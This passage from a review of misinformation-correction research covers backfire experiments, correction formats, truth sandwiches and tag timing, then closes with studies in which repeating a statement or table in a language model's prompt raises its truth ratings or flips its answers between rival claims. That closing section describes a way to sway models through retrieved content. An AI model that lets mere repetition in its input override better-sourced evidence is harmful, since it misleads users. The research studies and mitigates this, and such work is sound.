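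Belief in the facts, by contrast, rose when participants read that the facts were true, and stayed up throughout the week when belief in the myths was recovering. Swire and colleagues attribute this difference to the two kinds of memory. Familiarity and recollection both favour answering "true" for a confirmed fact, but for a refuted myth familiarity favours "true" and recollection favours "false", so the answer shifts towards "true" as recollection fades. The evidence for this is indirect, because they varied conditions that weaken recollection but not how familiar the statements were.

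Lewandowsky saw the asymmetry as a reason to keep the theory. He interpreted the experiments as showing that a correction overrides familiarity as long as people can still recollect the correction. He suggested that a backfire effect might appear when people pay little attention to the correction, as when a driver hears one on the radio. He also pointed to an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, then unpublished, in which participants saw fake news headlines with a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. Participants later rated these headlines as more accurate than fake headlines they had not seen.

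Pennycook and colleagues found that people who had seen headlines with a warning believed them more than people who had never seen them. This is some of the better evidence for the original worry that repeating a myth to correct it can strengthen belief in it. Its scope is limited because the warning only marked the headlines as disputed, which worked less well than a plain "false" label in a study that Ye and colleagues cite. A refutation that explains the error is likely to work better than either.

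Other experiments suggested that corrections work better when they repeat the myth. Cameron and colleagues (2013) tested several messages about the flu vaccine, including the "myths vs. facts" flyer, and measured participants' knowledge before reading and a week after. All the messages reduced misconceptions, but the myths-and-facts format did best and the facts-only message did worst. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) likewise found that a correction reduced the influence of misinformation more when it repeated the misinformation. The proposed explanation is that people must notice a conflict between their belief and the correction before they revise the belief, and a correction that omits the myth may not make that conflict apparent.

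### Claims that people had never met

Participants in these studies often knew the myth already. Hassan and Barber found that the first exposure to a claim raises belief most, so a correction that introduces a new falsehood is a harder test of whether myths can be safely repeated. Swire and colleagues thought this was the case in which repetition might still do harm.

Three online experiments published in 2020, with 1,718 participants in total, tested for a familiarity backfire effect. The researchers began with 48 obscure claims and kept six true and six false ones that hardly anyone had heard. One of the true claims was that the national animal of Scotland is the unicorn. They presented each claim as a social media post. A correction repeated the post with the word "FALSE" and a red cross, and gave no explanation, since an explanation would have made the correction easier to remember. Participants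 returned a week later for the final test. A comparison group that had never seen the claims took only this test.

The final test began with indirect questions, which asked participants to agree or disagree with statements that would follow if the claim were true. The researchers chose these as their main measure because a direct question about a claim also exposes the comparison group to it. The indirect and direct measures both ran from 0 to 10. The table gives the average scores on the false claims for people who had never seen them and for people who had seen them only in a correction a week earlier.

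| Experiment | Indirect questions: never saw claim | Indirect questions: correction only | Direct rating: never saw claim | Direct rating: correction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 | 4.38 | 4.39 |
| 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 | 4.29 | 3.99 |
| 3, easy memory task | 5.11 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 4.02 |
| 3, hard memory task | 5.11 | 5.08 | 4.52 | 4.16 |

The first experiment produced a small backfire effect on the indirect questions, a difference of 0.34 points (p = .022), but none on the direct ratings. When the second experiment repeated the same conditions with more than twice as many people, the difference on the indirect questions disappeared.

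The third experiment tested corrections on distracted people, much like Lewandowsky's example of a driver listening to the radio. Before each correction, participants saw a pattern of dots that they had to recognise afterwards. Hard patterns left less attention for the correction than easy ones. With an easy pattern, the correction still reduced reliance on the false claim after a week. With a hard pattern, the benefit on the indirect questions disappeared, but participants did not rely on the claim more than people who had never seen it.

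The pooled indirect answers from all three experiments were about nine times more probable if corrections had no effect on belief after a week than if they had one. The direct ratings were inconclusive, although the averages were lower in the corrected groups. The researchers recruited the comparison group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, which weakens the comparison. Its members took a single test, whereas 16% to 32% of the corrected participants did not return for the second session. Those who did return may have been more careful people, which could have hidden a small backfire.

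The second experiment also tested people immediately, which shows how quickly a bare correction wears off. Participants who had just read that a claim was false gave it a direct rating 1.92 points lower than people who had never seen it. A week later the difference was only 0.30 points and not statistically significant. Telling participants that a true claim was true raised its rating by 1.79 points immediately and by 1.94 points after a week. Swire and colleagues had found the same asymmetry, but this experiment measured it against people who had not seen the claims. The asymmetry was weaker on the indirect questions, where the effect of confirming a true claim also faded considerably.

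A correction can still help even if it only returns belief to the level of people who know nothing about the claim. In the second experiment, another group saw the false claims without any correction and rated them at 5.06 a week later, compared with 3.82 for people who saw the claims and then the corrections. This comparison is often the relevant one because most people who read a refutation of a popular myth will encounter the myth elsewhere.

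### Denials of something nobody had said

Autry and Duarte (2021) posed a more direct challenge, arguing that earlier experiments had used corrections that readers could easily make sense of, either because the claim was a stereotype or because the correction stated the claim and then labeled it false. Linguists call a denial "licensed" when the reader can see why somebody would make it. A denial of something unexpected takes more work to understand, so it may make the denied idea more memorable.

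Autry and Duarte tested this with short passages. One version said that a car "was not blue" although nothing earlier had suggested that it was. Readers of this version later relied on the denied detail more than readers of a version that never mentioned it, which is a backfire by the second baseline. However, the result came from a single story, and the effect was no longer significant in a second experiment with a wider range of stories.

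The result may also have another explanation. Writers don't normally deny a trivial detail unless somebody has reason to think it true, so a reader told that a table "turned out to be not square" may infer that a square table was mentioned somewhere. The denial would then raise belief mostly through a sensible inference about the writer rather than through familiarity.

In three experiments published in 2023, with 1,156 participants, researchers tried to reproduce the effect with more natural denials. They wrote news reports about events such as a football club leaving out its star player. Some versions said he had failed a drug test, which the club later denied. Others included only the denial, and control versions mentioned no cause. The researchers had checked in advance that readers did not find the denials strange.

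In the first experiment, participants answered open questions about the reports, such as what a good headline would be. Those who had read only the denial did not mention the drug test significantly more often than those who had read no cause (p = .151). The second experiment used rating scales and tested 604 people, some immediately and some after a week. Immediately after reading, a denial on its own lowered reliance on the false cause by 0.48 standard deviations. After a week, the effect was indistinguishable from zero (0.04 standard deviations), and the data were about 12 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. When the report had first given the false cause, the denial lowered reliance by 0.89 standard deviations immediately and by 0.39 after a week.

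The third experiment tested how readers respond to denials they have reason to doubt. In two of the reports, the person making the denial had an interest in the matter. An athlete's agent denied the failed drug test, and a city spokesperson denied that the cost of a sports stadium had caused a budget deficit. In the other two reports, about a house fire and a car crash, readers had less reason for doubt. On the open questions, the less credible denials made participants mention the false cause more often than the control reports did (p = .020). One participant wrote of the stadium "so it is probably due to the sports arena". On the rating scales, the same denials had no measurable effect, and the more credible denials reduced reliance on the false cause.

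The open questions can exaggerate a backfire, because people who have read no cause almost never mention the one the researchers have in mind, so their score is close to zero and can only go up. But the participant's reasoning about the stadium is plausible, and people also react this way to self-serving denials outside the laboratory. A correction can probably fail this way when it comes from someone with an interest in the matter, but a refutation in a neutral source gives readers little reason to think like this.

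### A vaccine study that did find a backfire

The strongest published evidence for a familiarity backfire effect comes from Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*. They randomly assigned 120 students in Edinburgh and Naples to four groups. One read a booklet that paired ten vaccine myths with facts from the World Health Organization. Another saw charts comparing the risks of the diseases with those of the vaccine. A third saw photographs of sick, unvaccinated children, and the control group read unrelated advice on safe healthcare. All the students answered three questions, one each about autism, side effects and willingness to vaccinate a future child, immediately and again a week later.

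Right after reading, the myths-and-facts group did not differ significantly from the control group. A week later, its members agreed more with the statement that some vaccines cause autism, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale (p = .002), and were more hesitant about vaccination, by 0.97 points on a six-point scale. Their belief in side effects rose by 0.70 points over the week, but the gap of about 0.6 points from the control group was not significant. The photographs had a larger effect on belief in side effects, raising it 2.17 points above the control group's.

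The autism result meets the second baseline, and the memory account predicts the delay. But the result calls for caution, partly because each group had only 30 people. The autism ratings had a standard deviation of 0.93 points, so the gap from the control group was nearly 0.9 standard deviations, more than twice the average illusory truth effect after correction for publication bias. It would be surprising if reading a myth once, next to its refutation, raised belief so much more than repetition alone usually does. The researchers also measured vaccine attitudes before the intervention but left them out of the analysis, so they could not show that the groups had started out alike. In 2019, Pluviano and colleagues reported the same pattern in 60 parents.

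Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with the original materials and 380 adults in the United Kingdom. They added a group that read the ten myths labeled "myth", without the facts. If repetition causes a backfire, it should be largest in this group, whose members have almost nothing to remember except the myths. They also replaced the single questions with seven per topic and asked one question on each topic beforehand, so they could use both baselines.

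No group had significantly stronger misconceptions or greater hesitancy than the control group, immediately or a week later. Immediately after reading, the myths-and-facts group was less concerned about side effects than the control group and believed less strongly in a link between vaccination and autism. After a week, both differences had shrunk and were no longer significant by the researchers' chosen test. The group that read only the labelled myths did not differ significantly from the control group at either time. None of the materials changed people's willingness to vaccinate.

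Ecker and colleagues then looked for a backfire effect where others had suggested it might occur. They examined the third of participants with the strongest anti-vaccine attitudes, the parents among them, and answers to the original three questions alone, and found no backfire. With 70 to 81 people in each group, they could have missed a small effect, but they were very unlikely to have missed one as large as Pluviano and colleagues had reported.

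The replication also shows why a before-and-after comparison is not enough. Concern about vaccines fell during the experiment even in the control group, whose members had only read tips on avoiding medical errors. Without a control group, the fact sheets would have looked like an effective vaccine campaign. Pluviano and colleagues tested students in 2016, partly in Italy, where vaccine hesitancy was fairly high, while Ecker and colleagues tested British adults in 2021. The original result may therefore have been real in its setting, although the later test deserves more weight because it had more people and better measures.

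### How unreliable questions create apparent backfires

Swire-Thompson and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of the evidence for backfires comes from unreliable measures. A measure is reliable if it gives nearly the same answer when nothing has changed. People asked twice to rate a statement about vaccines often choose a slightly different number the second time because they read it differently or had no firm opinion. If researchers count every rating that rose after a correction as a backfire, they will include many of these changes.

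Random error in people's answers can make a correction appear to backfire for some of them even when no one's belief rises. Suppose that a correction lowers everyone's belief by half a point, and that each answer differs from the person's real belief by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The measured change includes the errors in both the before and after answers, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. If the errors are normally distributed, 36% of people appear to believe the myth more than before. Averaging seven questions with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the change to about 0.53, and only 17% then appear to believe the myth more.

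Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that corrections most often seemed to backfire on the statements with the least stable answers. Ecker and colleagues allow a similar check by reporting the share of people in each group whose concern about vaccines, averaged over three questions, was higher than before they read anything.

| What participants read | Immediately after reading | A week later |
|---|---|---|
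| Unrelated advice (control) | 20% | 10% |
| Myths labelled as myths | 20% | 16% |
| Myths with facts | 5% | 12% |
| Charts comparing risks | 19% | 18% |
| Photographs of sick children | 15% | 15% |

One in five people in the control group became more concerned about vaccines after reading about something else, so a researcher should expect that rate of apparent backfires even without a correction. The rate was the same among people who had just read the labelled myths. After a week, it was somewhat higher for the labelled myths (13 of 79 people) than for the control group (7 of 70), but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

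Random errors from unreliable answers are equally likely to push a rating up or down, so they do not favour the corrected group. But they do make the averages of small groups vary widely. If many teams run small experiments and journals prefer surprising results, published studies will include some large backfires that larger studies cannot reproduce. The first of the three 2020 experiments might have entered the literature this way if the researchers had stopped there.

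The argument fits the results of Pluviano and colleagues less well. Their control group's average answer on autism did not change over the week, while the myths-and-facts group's average rose by 1.13 points, so the single question does not seem to have been especially unstable in their study. The main reason to doubt their result is that a larger experiment with the same materials did not reproduce it.

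### What became of the advice

The recommendation to leave the myth out of a correction has lost most of its support. Swire and colleagues now advise communicators to state the myth explicitly, explain why it is wrong, and repeat the correction, because its effect wears off. Repeating it is in some tension with the memory account, since each repetition also makes the myth more familiar. Swire and colleagues accept that risk because people forget the correction faster than they lose the sense that the myth is familiar.

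The researchers who ran the 2020 experiments still recommend mentioning the myth only once, since further mentions add familiarity without making the correction clearer. They also distinguish belief in a claim from the way a correction frames a subject. If an official denies any plans for a carbon tax, listeners may believe the denial and still think of climate policy as a matter of taxes. Experiments that measure only belief in the denied claim would count that correction as a success.

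## Experiments on the order of myth and fact in a correction

Most researchers now accept that a correction can state the myth, but they have disagreed about whether to put it before or after the facts, and some still leave it out. The table shows one correction in four formats, adapted from an item in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021).

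| Format | Correction |
|---|---|
| Myth, then fact | It is a myth that alcohol helps people sleep. A drink before bed disrupts REM sleep and causes repeated waking later in the night. |
| Fact, then myth | A drink before bed disrupts REM sleep and causes repeated waking later in the night. It is a myth that alcohol helps people sleep. |
| Fact, myth, fact (the "truth sandwich") | A drink before bed disrupts REM sleep. It is a myth that alcohol helps people sleep. Drinkers wake repeatedly later in the night. |
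| Fact alone | A drink before bed disrupts REM sleep and causes repeated waking later in the night. |

Fact alone differs from the other formats in content as well as order, because it never mentions the claim that it contradicts.

### Why researchers expected each format to work

Fact-checkers have traditionally stated the myth first. One argument for this order is conflict detection, since stating the myth brings the old belief to mind just before the fact that contradicts it. Another is recency, the tendency to remember best what one learned last. In a 2015 experiment, readers learned of several possible causes of an event, and the experimenters later withdrew one. The cause presented last influenced readers' reasoning the most and was the hardest to retract.

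The argument for putting the fact first is that people tend to give more weight to early information (primacy), as they do when forming an impression of a stranger. The opening fact may also frame how readers interpret the myth. The truth sandwich puts facts in the two favoured positions, the beginning and the end, and the myth in the middle.

People who prefer corrections that state only the fact worry that repeating a myth makes it more familiar. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2017), in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, argued that articles pairing myths with facts may backfire because repetition reinforces the myths. Swire-Thompson and colleagues mention another possible advantage of stating only facts, unrelated to familiarity. Someone who reads a list of true and false claims may later forget which were which, and a list of only true claims avoids that confusion.

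### Four experiments on order

In the first experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, 588 American adults read an article in which contrarian scientists disputed the human causes of global warming. They then read a correction of about 560 words and answered questions immediately. Average accuracy on six questions was nearly the same whether the correction put the myth first, put the fact first or gave only the fact, at 3.50 to 3.64 on a five-point scale.

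The formats differed on a question about what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave 97%. Participants' average estimate was 89% after reading the fact first, 88% after the fact alone and 77% after the myth first. Format explained about 5% of the variation in these estimates. This is the best result for putting the fact first, but it comes from a single question.

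The second experiment took place in a free online course on climate science denial. The 1,002 students watched the same lecture videos, with the myth first in some lectures and the fact first in others. They took the same test in week 1, before the lectures, and in week 6. The average knowledge score rose from 4.31 to 4.56 out of 5, and order made no measurable difference. But the students knew so much at the start that a difference would have been hard to detect.

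The other two experiments used 15 myths about the brain, alcohol, animals, hypnotism and flu, with corrections of about 65 words. Each participant read about four of these topics, each in a different format, and the remaining topic served as an uncorrected control. The table shows how far each format lowered belief in the myths compared with the control. The effect size is

d = √(F / n),

where F is the test statistic that Swire-Thompson and colleagues report for the comparison and n is the number of participants. It expresses the average reduction in belief in standard deviations of participants' individual reductions.

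| Format | Tested immediately (99 online workers) | Tested after one or three weeks (197 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Myth, then fact | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Fact, then myth | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Fact alone | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Myth, then fact, with no true claims in the list | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The two columns describe different groups of people, so they do not show that corrections grow stronger with time. Among the students, belief in the myths was higher after three weeks than after one.

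All the correction formats reduced belief in the myths. In the immediate test, myth first did not differ significantly from any other format. After a delay, it reduced belief more than fact first did (p = .007), and it also did better on indirect questions, such as whether to advise a friend with insomnia against drinking wine before bed. The advantage was small (d ≈ 0.19, compared with 0.89 for myth first against no correction). Recency or conflict detection could explain it, since both predict that myth first works better.

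Fact alone did not do better than myth first after one to three weeks, when people had forgotten part of the correction, though it should have if familiarity were a serious problem. The data were about eight times more probable if the two formats were equally effective than if they were not. Removing true claims from the list did not significantly help either, and students who had read only refutations on a topic later rated true statements on that topic as less true than students who had read nothing about it did. They may have inferred that any claim on the topic was likely to be false. Swire-Thompson and colleagues suspect that the lower ratings are an artefact of testing a small set of closely related claims.

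### Corrections that leave the myth out

In other experiments, stating only the fact worked less well than stating the myth too. *Can Repeating False Information Help People Remember True Information?*, on Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes how Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) gave 60 undergraduates pairs of news stories. In half of the pairs, the second story retracted something in the first. Some retractions gave only the new claim, some also implied that it revised an earlier claim without saying what that claim was, and some stated both claims. Participants relied on the retracted claim most when the second story gave only the new claim, and least when it stated both. They answered soon after reading, so the experiment cannot show whether the advantage of stating both claims lasts for weeks.

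Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* (2024) reports a similar result for 152 college students exposed to misinformation. Those who read an article containing only the facts kept more misconceptions than those whose article identified the false claims first. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-movement study, also found that an explicit reminder reduced the influence of retracted information. Participants given a reminder better recalled the original cause, its replacement and the retraction. This supports the conflict-detection account, because a reader who remembers all three can see how they relate.

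These results may differ from those of Swire-Thompson and colleagues because the experiments differed in how clearly the fact contradicted the myth. A person who believes that alcohol helps sleep will probably notice the conflict on reading that alcohol harms sleep, even if the correction never mentions the belief. But a news story that gives a new cause for a fire does not necessarily rule out the old one. If this explanation is right, a correction needs to state the myth when the fact alone would leave the conflict unclear. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their materials, participants and test timing.

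### Tests of the truth sandwich

Two studies found that truth sandwiches work, but neither compared them with another correction format. In *Debunking nutrition myths*, König (2023) randomly assigned 302 people to read either a truth sandwich about one of three nutrition myths or a text about healthy eating. The truth sandwich lowered agreement with the myth it targeted. *Debunking Meat Myths Using the Truth Sandwich* tested 537 German meat consumers immediately and two weeks later, also against a control text. According to the University of Bonn's announcement of the results (2025), the format can debunk such myths in the short term.

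Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp (2025), in *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation*, compared truth sandwiches with myth-first corrections in two preregistered experiments with 1,046 participants in total. Participants rated their belief in myths about cancer, read corrections in one of the two formats or no correction, and rated the myths again. The second experiment added a test after two weeks. Both formats strongly reduced belief, and Bayesian analyses favoured no difference between them, both immediately and after two weeks.

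The *Supplementary Materials for Truth Sandwich* show that both formats used the same paragraphs and differed only in the position of the one that stated the myth and called it false. This isolates the effect of order, but it also weakened some of the sandwiches. The one about artificial sweeteners, for example, opens by explaining what sweeteners are and that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved six of them. These facts are accurate but don't directly contradict the claim that sweeteners cause cancer. A sandwich that opened with a more direct fact might do a little better.

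The supplement also reports that, among the participants most favourable to alternative medicine, corrections in both formats lowered scores on indirect questions immediately but not reliably after two weeks.

The truth sandwich may have other advantages. In *Beyond Belief Correction* (2024), people who read one were more likely to think the fact-checkers wanted to inform them, and they were the least resistant to reading more fact-checks. The researchers still suggest that a more traditional fact-check may be better when the main aim is to correct a false belief. For a publisher whose readers distrust fact-checkers, the difference in trust could matter more than a small difference in belief.

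### Tags before, during and after a headline

Social media companies often attach only a short tag to a false story, so the tag's timing is one of the few things they can vary. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues tested the effect of timing in two experiments with 2,683 people. Participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from 1 to 4. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag immediately before each headline, some saw it alongside the headline, and some saw it immediately after their rating. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

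| When the tag appeared | Change in rating of false headlines, compared with control | Change in misclassified headlines, true and false |
|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.04 (not significant) | +6.6% in one experiment, −5.7% in the other |
| During | −0.08 | −8.6% |
| After | −0.12 | −25.3% |

Tags improved participants' ability to tell true from false headlines the most when shown after the headline. For false headlines alone, however, the difference between tags shown during and after reading was not significant (p = .154). The later tags had an advantage mostly because participants were more likely to remember true headlines as true.

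This result counts against the idea that misinformation persists mainly because people refuse to revise their beliefs. If that were so, a tag shown before the headline should work best, since the reader would have no belief to revise. Brashier and colleagues argue that people store both the claim and its correction, and forget the correction sooner. A tag that follows a judgement acts as feedback, which people tend to remember well. This explanation fits the review by Ye and colleagues, in which feedback after a statement reduced the illusory truth effect more than labels did.

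Participants had to judge every headline before they saw the later tag, but people scrolling through a feed may form no judgement for the tag to confirm or correct. Half of the headlines were false, a much higher share than on social media. Brashier and colleagues suggest that rarer "false" tags might be more surprising and therefore easier to remember.

### The effect of order and the effect of an explanation

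The experiments on tags used one-word verdicts, while the experiments on order gave every corrected group an explanation. This may be why timing mattered more for the tags. The effect of a one-word correction depends on whether people remember the word and connect it to the right headline. But someone who has read why alcohol disrupts sleep can reconstruct the answer after forgetting the verdict. An experiment could test this by varying both the timing of a tag and whether it comes with an explanation.

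The evidence that explanations help comes mostly from delayed tests. In *How effective is refuting facts in short or long form*, Flynn and Li summarise a 2020 study in which simple retractions and short factual refutations both reduced belief in false claims, but detailed refutations worked better as time passed. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky also found that the effects of detailed explanations tended to last longer than those of brief ones, but their brief explanations repeated the myth more often, so part of the difference could come from repetition.

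In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021), 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story received either a simple or a detailed explanation of why it was false, in direct or hedged wording. Neither the amount of detail nor the wording had much effect. This suggests that adding detail has limited value, but it does not show that a bare "false" would work as well, because even the simple version included some explanation.

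### What the Debunking Handbook now recommends

Twenty more researchers joined Cook and Lewandowsky for the second edition of the *Debunking Handbook*, published in October 2020 (Cook and BaerbelW, 2020). The blog post *Debunking myths* quotes the three main elements of the first edition, and ECAS's *Debunking of Fake Narratives* (2024) teaches the four steps of the second.

| | 2011 edition | 2020 edition |
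|---|---|---|
| Opening | Focus on core facts, not the myth | State the fact |
| The myth | Warn the reader before any mention of it | Warn the reader, then state it once |
| Explanation | Give an alternative explanation | Explain why the myth is wrong |
| Ending | Not among the three elements | Repeat the fact |

The biggest change is in the advice on mentioning the myth. The first edition advised against it where possible, while *The Debunking Handbook 2020* says that repeating the myth once, directly before the correction, helps people update their beliefs. The experiments on reminders support this advice, and those on format suggest that mentioning the myth at least does no harm. The handbook also warns against needless repetition. The evidence for this warning is mainly the illusory truth effect, because the experiments on format and reminders did not compare one mention of the myth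 with several in otherwise identical corrections.

The explanation also has reasonable support, mainly for its effect over weeks. The recommended order has much less support. The four steps form a truth sandwich, which worked no better than putting the myth first. After a delay, putting the fact first worked slightly worse than putting the myth first. Swire-Thompson, Cook, Ecker and Lewandowsky, who co-wrote the handbook, helped run the 2021 experiments on format, which appeared a year after the new edition.

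The one result that favoured opening with the fact concerned the scientific consensus on climate change, which fits into a short, memorable sentence. Swire-Thompson and colleagues propose that memorable facts may benefit from coming first, but they did not test this directly. The handbook similarly suggests that writers may do better to open with why the myth is false when the facts are too nuanced to summarise briefly.

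Both editions also recommend a warning before the myth. In the experiments by Brashier and colleagues, a "false" tag shown before a headline did not reliably reduce belief a week later. That tag had no accompanying explanation, unlike a warning in a full correction, so the result does not show whether such a warning helps.

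## Repeating statements to a language model in its prompt

A few research teams have run illusory truth experiments on language models inside a prompt, where the model reads statements first and rates their truth later. The results vary a lot from one model to another. The weights stay fixed, so these experiments show how a model responds to text in its prompt.

### The first version, with GPT-3

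Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, gave the same task to 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and 1,000 simulated participants. Each simulated participant was a run of OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) on its own selection from 100 statements written by the team, such as "Most American homes have a fridge" and "Spiders have exactly six legs".

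In the exposure phase, each participant rated 32 statements from 1 to 6. Some ratings were for truth, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the others were for interest, sentiment (sad to cheerful) or importance. In the test phase, each participant rated 32 statements, half of them repeated from the exposure phase.

GPT-3 keeps no memory between prompts, so two separate prompts could not have shown any effect of exposure. The test prompt therefore began with a recap of the exposure phase, in lines such as "Earlier you rated the interest of 'Most frogs are green' as I2: quite uninteresting". The model then rated the new list with the recap still in its prompt.

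The four scales served as a control. If repetition also made statements seem more interesting or important, it would be raising ratings in general, and the higher truth ratings would say little about belief. To measure the change, Griffin and colleagues fitted the equation

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5),

where r is a statement's average rating when it is new, r′ is its average rating when it is repeated, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale. The offset is the change for a statement that starts in the middle. The tilt shows how the change depends on the starting point.

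| Rating in the test phase | Offset, people | Offset, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, after rating something else | +0.26 | +0.54 |
| Truth, after rating truth | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Interest, after rating something else | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Sentiment, after rating something else | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Importance, after rating something else | −0.11 | 0.00 |

Only the offsets in the first row differed significantly from zero. The effect in GPT-3 looks twice as large as in people, but its confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.95 and overlapped the interval for people. The tilt was negative for both (−0.15 for people, −0.18 for GPT-3), so repetition raised ratings most for statements that started with low ones. According to the equation, a statement that GPT-3 rated 2 when new would rise to 2.81 after repetition, while one rated 5 would rise only to 5.27.

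Repetition changed GPT-3's ratings much as it changed people's, in both size and pattern, but the ratings themselves often differed. GPT-3 gave the statement about six-legged spiders an average truth rating of 6.0, while people gave it 2.0. The effect of repetition also varied more between statements in GPT-3 than in people, and Griffin and colleagues were not fully confident that another list of statements would give the same result.

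The second row of the table resembles the finding that the effect disappears when people judge a statement's truth the first time they encounter it. But the recap included the model's earlier truth rating, so GPT-3 could have produced the same result by copying that number.

Griffin and colleagues also discuss why a model would behave like this. Having already appeared in the prompt, a statement might change the network's internal activity in a way that makes the word "true" more probable, which would be a rough counterpart of fluency. Alternatively, the training text might contain many examples of people treating repeated claims as true, and the model might reproduce that pattern without anything like the human cause. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

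### Four newer models and a simulated news feed

OpenAI has since withdrawn text-davinci-003. In September 2026, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák used the same 100 statements in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* to test four models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They wanted to know whether language models can stand in for people in the social media simulations that researchers use to study how misinformation spreads. If real users come to believe claims they see repeatedly, simulated users should too.

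Each model played a Twitter user who looked through five feeds of four tweets and chose whether to share each tweet, comment on it or do nothing. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 tweets appeared once. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers ran this for every statement on each of the four scales, with ten different sets of surrounding tweets and three identical reruns, and collected 336,000 ratings.

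The study's title refers to the mere exposure effect, the tendency of people to like things more as they become familiar, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968. If a model rates a repeated tweet as truer, more important and more cheerful, familiarity is probably raising every rating, and reporting only the truth rating as illusory truth would be misleading. The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones.

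| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 | Illusory truth |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 | Mere exposure |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 | Small illusory truth effect, reversed exposure effect |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 | No effect on truth |

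None of the four models reproduced the 2023 pattern, in which truth ratings rose and the other ratings stayed flat. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, but those rose too. They also fitted an equation like the one from 2023. At the higher of their two randomness settings, Gemma's offset was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance, so repetition raised both ratings almost equally for a statement that started in the middle of the scale. The averages in the table probably differ because repetition raised low ratings the most, and Gemma's truth ratings started lower than its importance ratings. The list contains 65 false statements, 25 true ones and ten matters of opinion.

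The model's own reactions may also affect its ratings, because they stay in the conversation. In the published sample conversation, the model shared the repeated tweet in the last two feeds before rating it 5, or "possibly true". It may have rated the claim higher partly to be consistent with having shared it. Reactions could also lower a rating. In the same conversation, the model commented on a different tweet to point out that the Orange-tufted Spiderhunter is a bird, not a fish. A model that posted such a comment on the repeated tweet would later read its own refutation alongside the claim. Some of the differences between models could therefore come from how they reacted to the tweets.

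The particular tweets that filled the feed accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, and the statement itself for about 24%. Repetition, the scale and the model together accounted for 6.4%. The average effects are still precise because the sample was large, but in a single conversation the rest of the prompt can easily affect a rating more than repetition does.

All four models are small because simulations with many users need fast models. Larger models may behave differently. Bouleimen and colleagues contrast their null result for GPT-5-nano with *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), which reported a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion. That study asked models for their position before and after a task. The two results may be compatible, since a discussion supplies arguments and a repeated tweet adds nothing new.

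### Repetition against a rival claim

In the experiments described so far, the model rates a single statement. In practice, a model often has to choose between conflicting claims, such as when a search tool adds documents to its prompt that contradict each other.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models on such conflicts. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations that differed in one detail, such as a person's profession, and asked each model which version was right. When each table appeared once, most models favoured a government agency's version over a social media user's. The researchers then strengthened the support for the social media version in three ways.

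| Support for the social media version | Average shift towards it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30 |
| Identical tables from two different users | 34 |
| One table that names both users as sources | 6 |

Showing the same user's table twice reversed the preference in every model, even though it adds no evidence. Naming a second user without repeating the text does add a little evidence but had little effect, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect in people, though their models chose between two answers and gave no truth ratings. Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice reduced the shift, but in most cases did not restore the original preference. Finetuning one small model to answer the same way with and without the repeated table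 worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources' credibility, it reduced the shift by 79% in one comparison.

The models could not have learned anything about these fictional people in training. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used real questions, to which a model may already have learned an answer. For example, after a question about how many months an American senator served before his death, they added the sentence "'Five' is true". They repeated such sentences up to 1,000 times and tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Some answers changed almost immediately, others changed only after many repetitions, and some never changed.

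Part of the explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a network combines information from earlier tokens. Attention takes a weighted average. In a simplified version, suppose that the rest of the prompt has total weight W and contributes the content u, and that each copy of the repeated sentence has weight w and contributes the content v. After N copies, the result is

(W·u + N·w·v) / (W + N·w).

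If one copy has half the weight of everything else, one copy makes up 33% of the average, ten copies make up 83%, and a hundred make up 98%. Further copies change almost nothing. In a real network the weights also depend on the distance between tokens, but Hu and colleagues prove that the result still settles, layer by layer, under assumptions that include a prompt of unlimited length. The model's answer changes if the settled state gives the asserted answer a higher score than the original one. Otherwise, no amount of repetition will change it.

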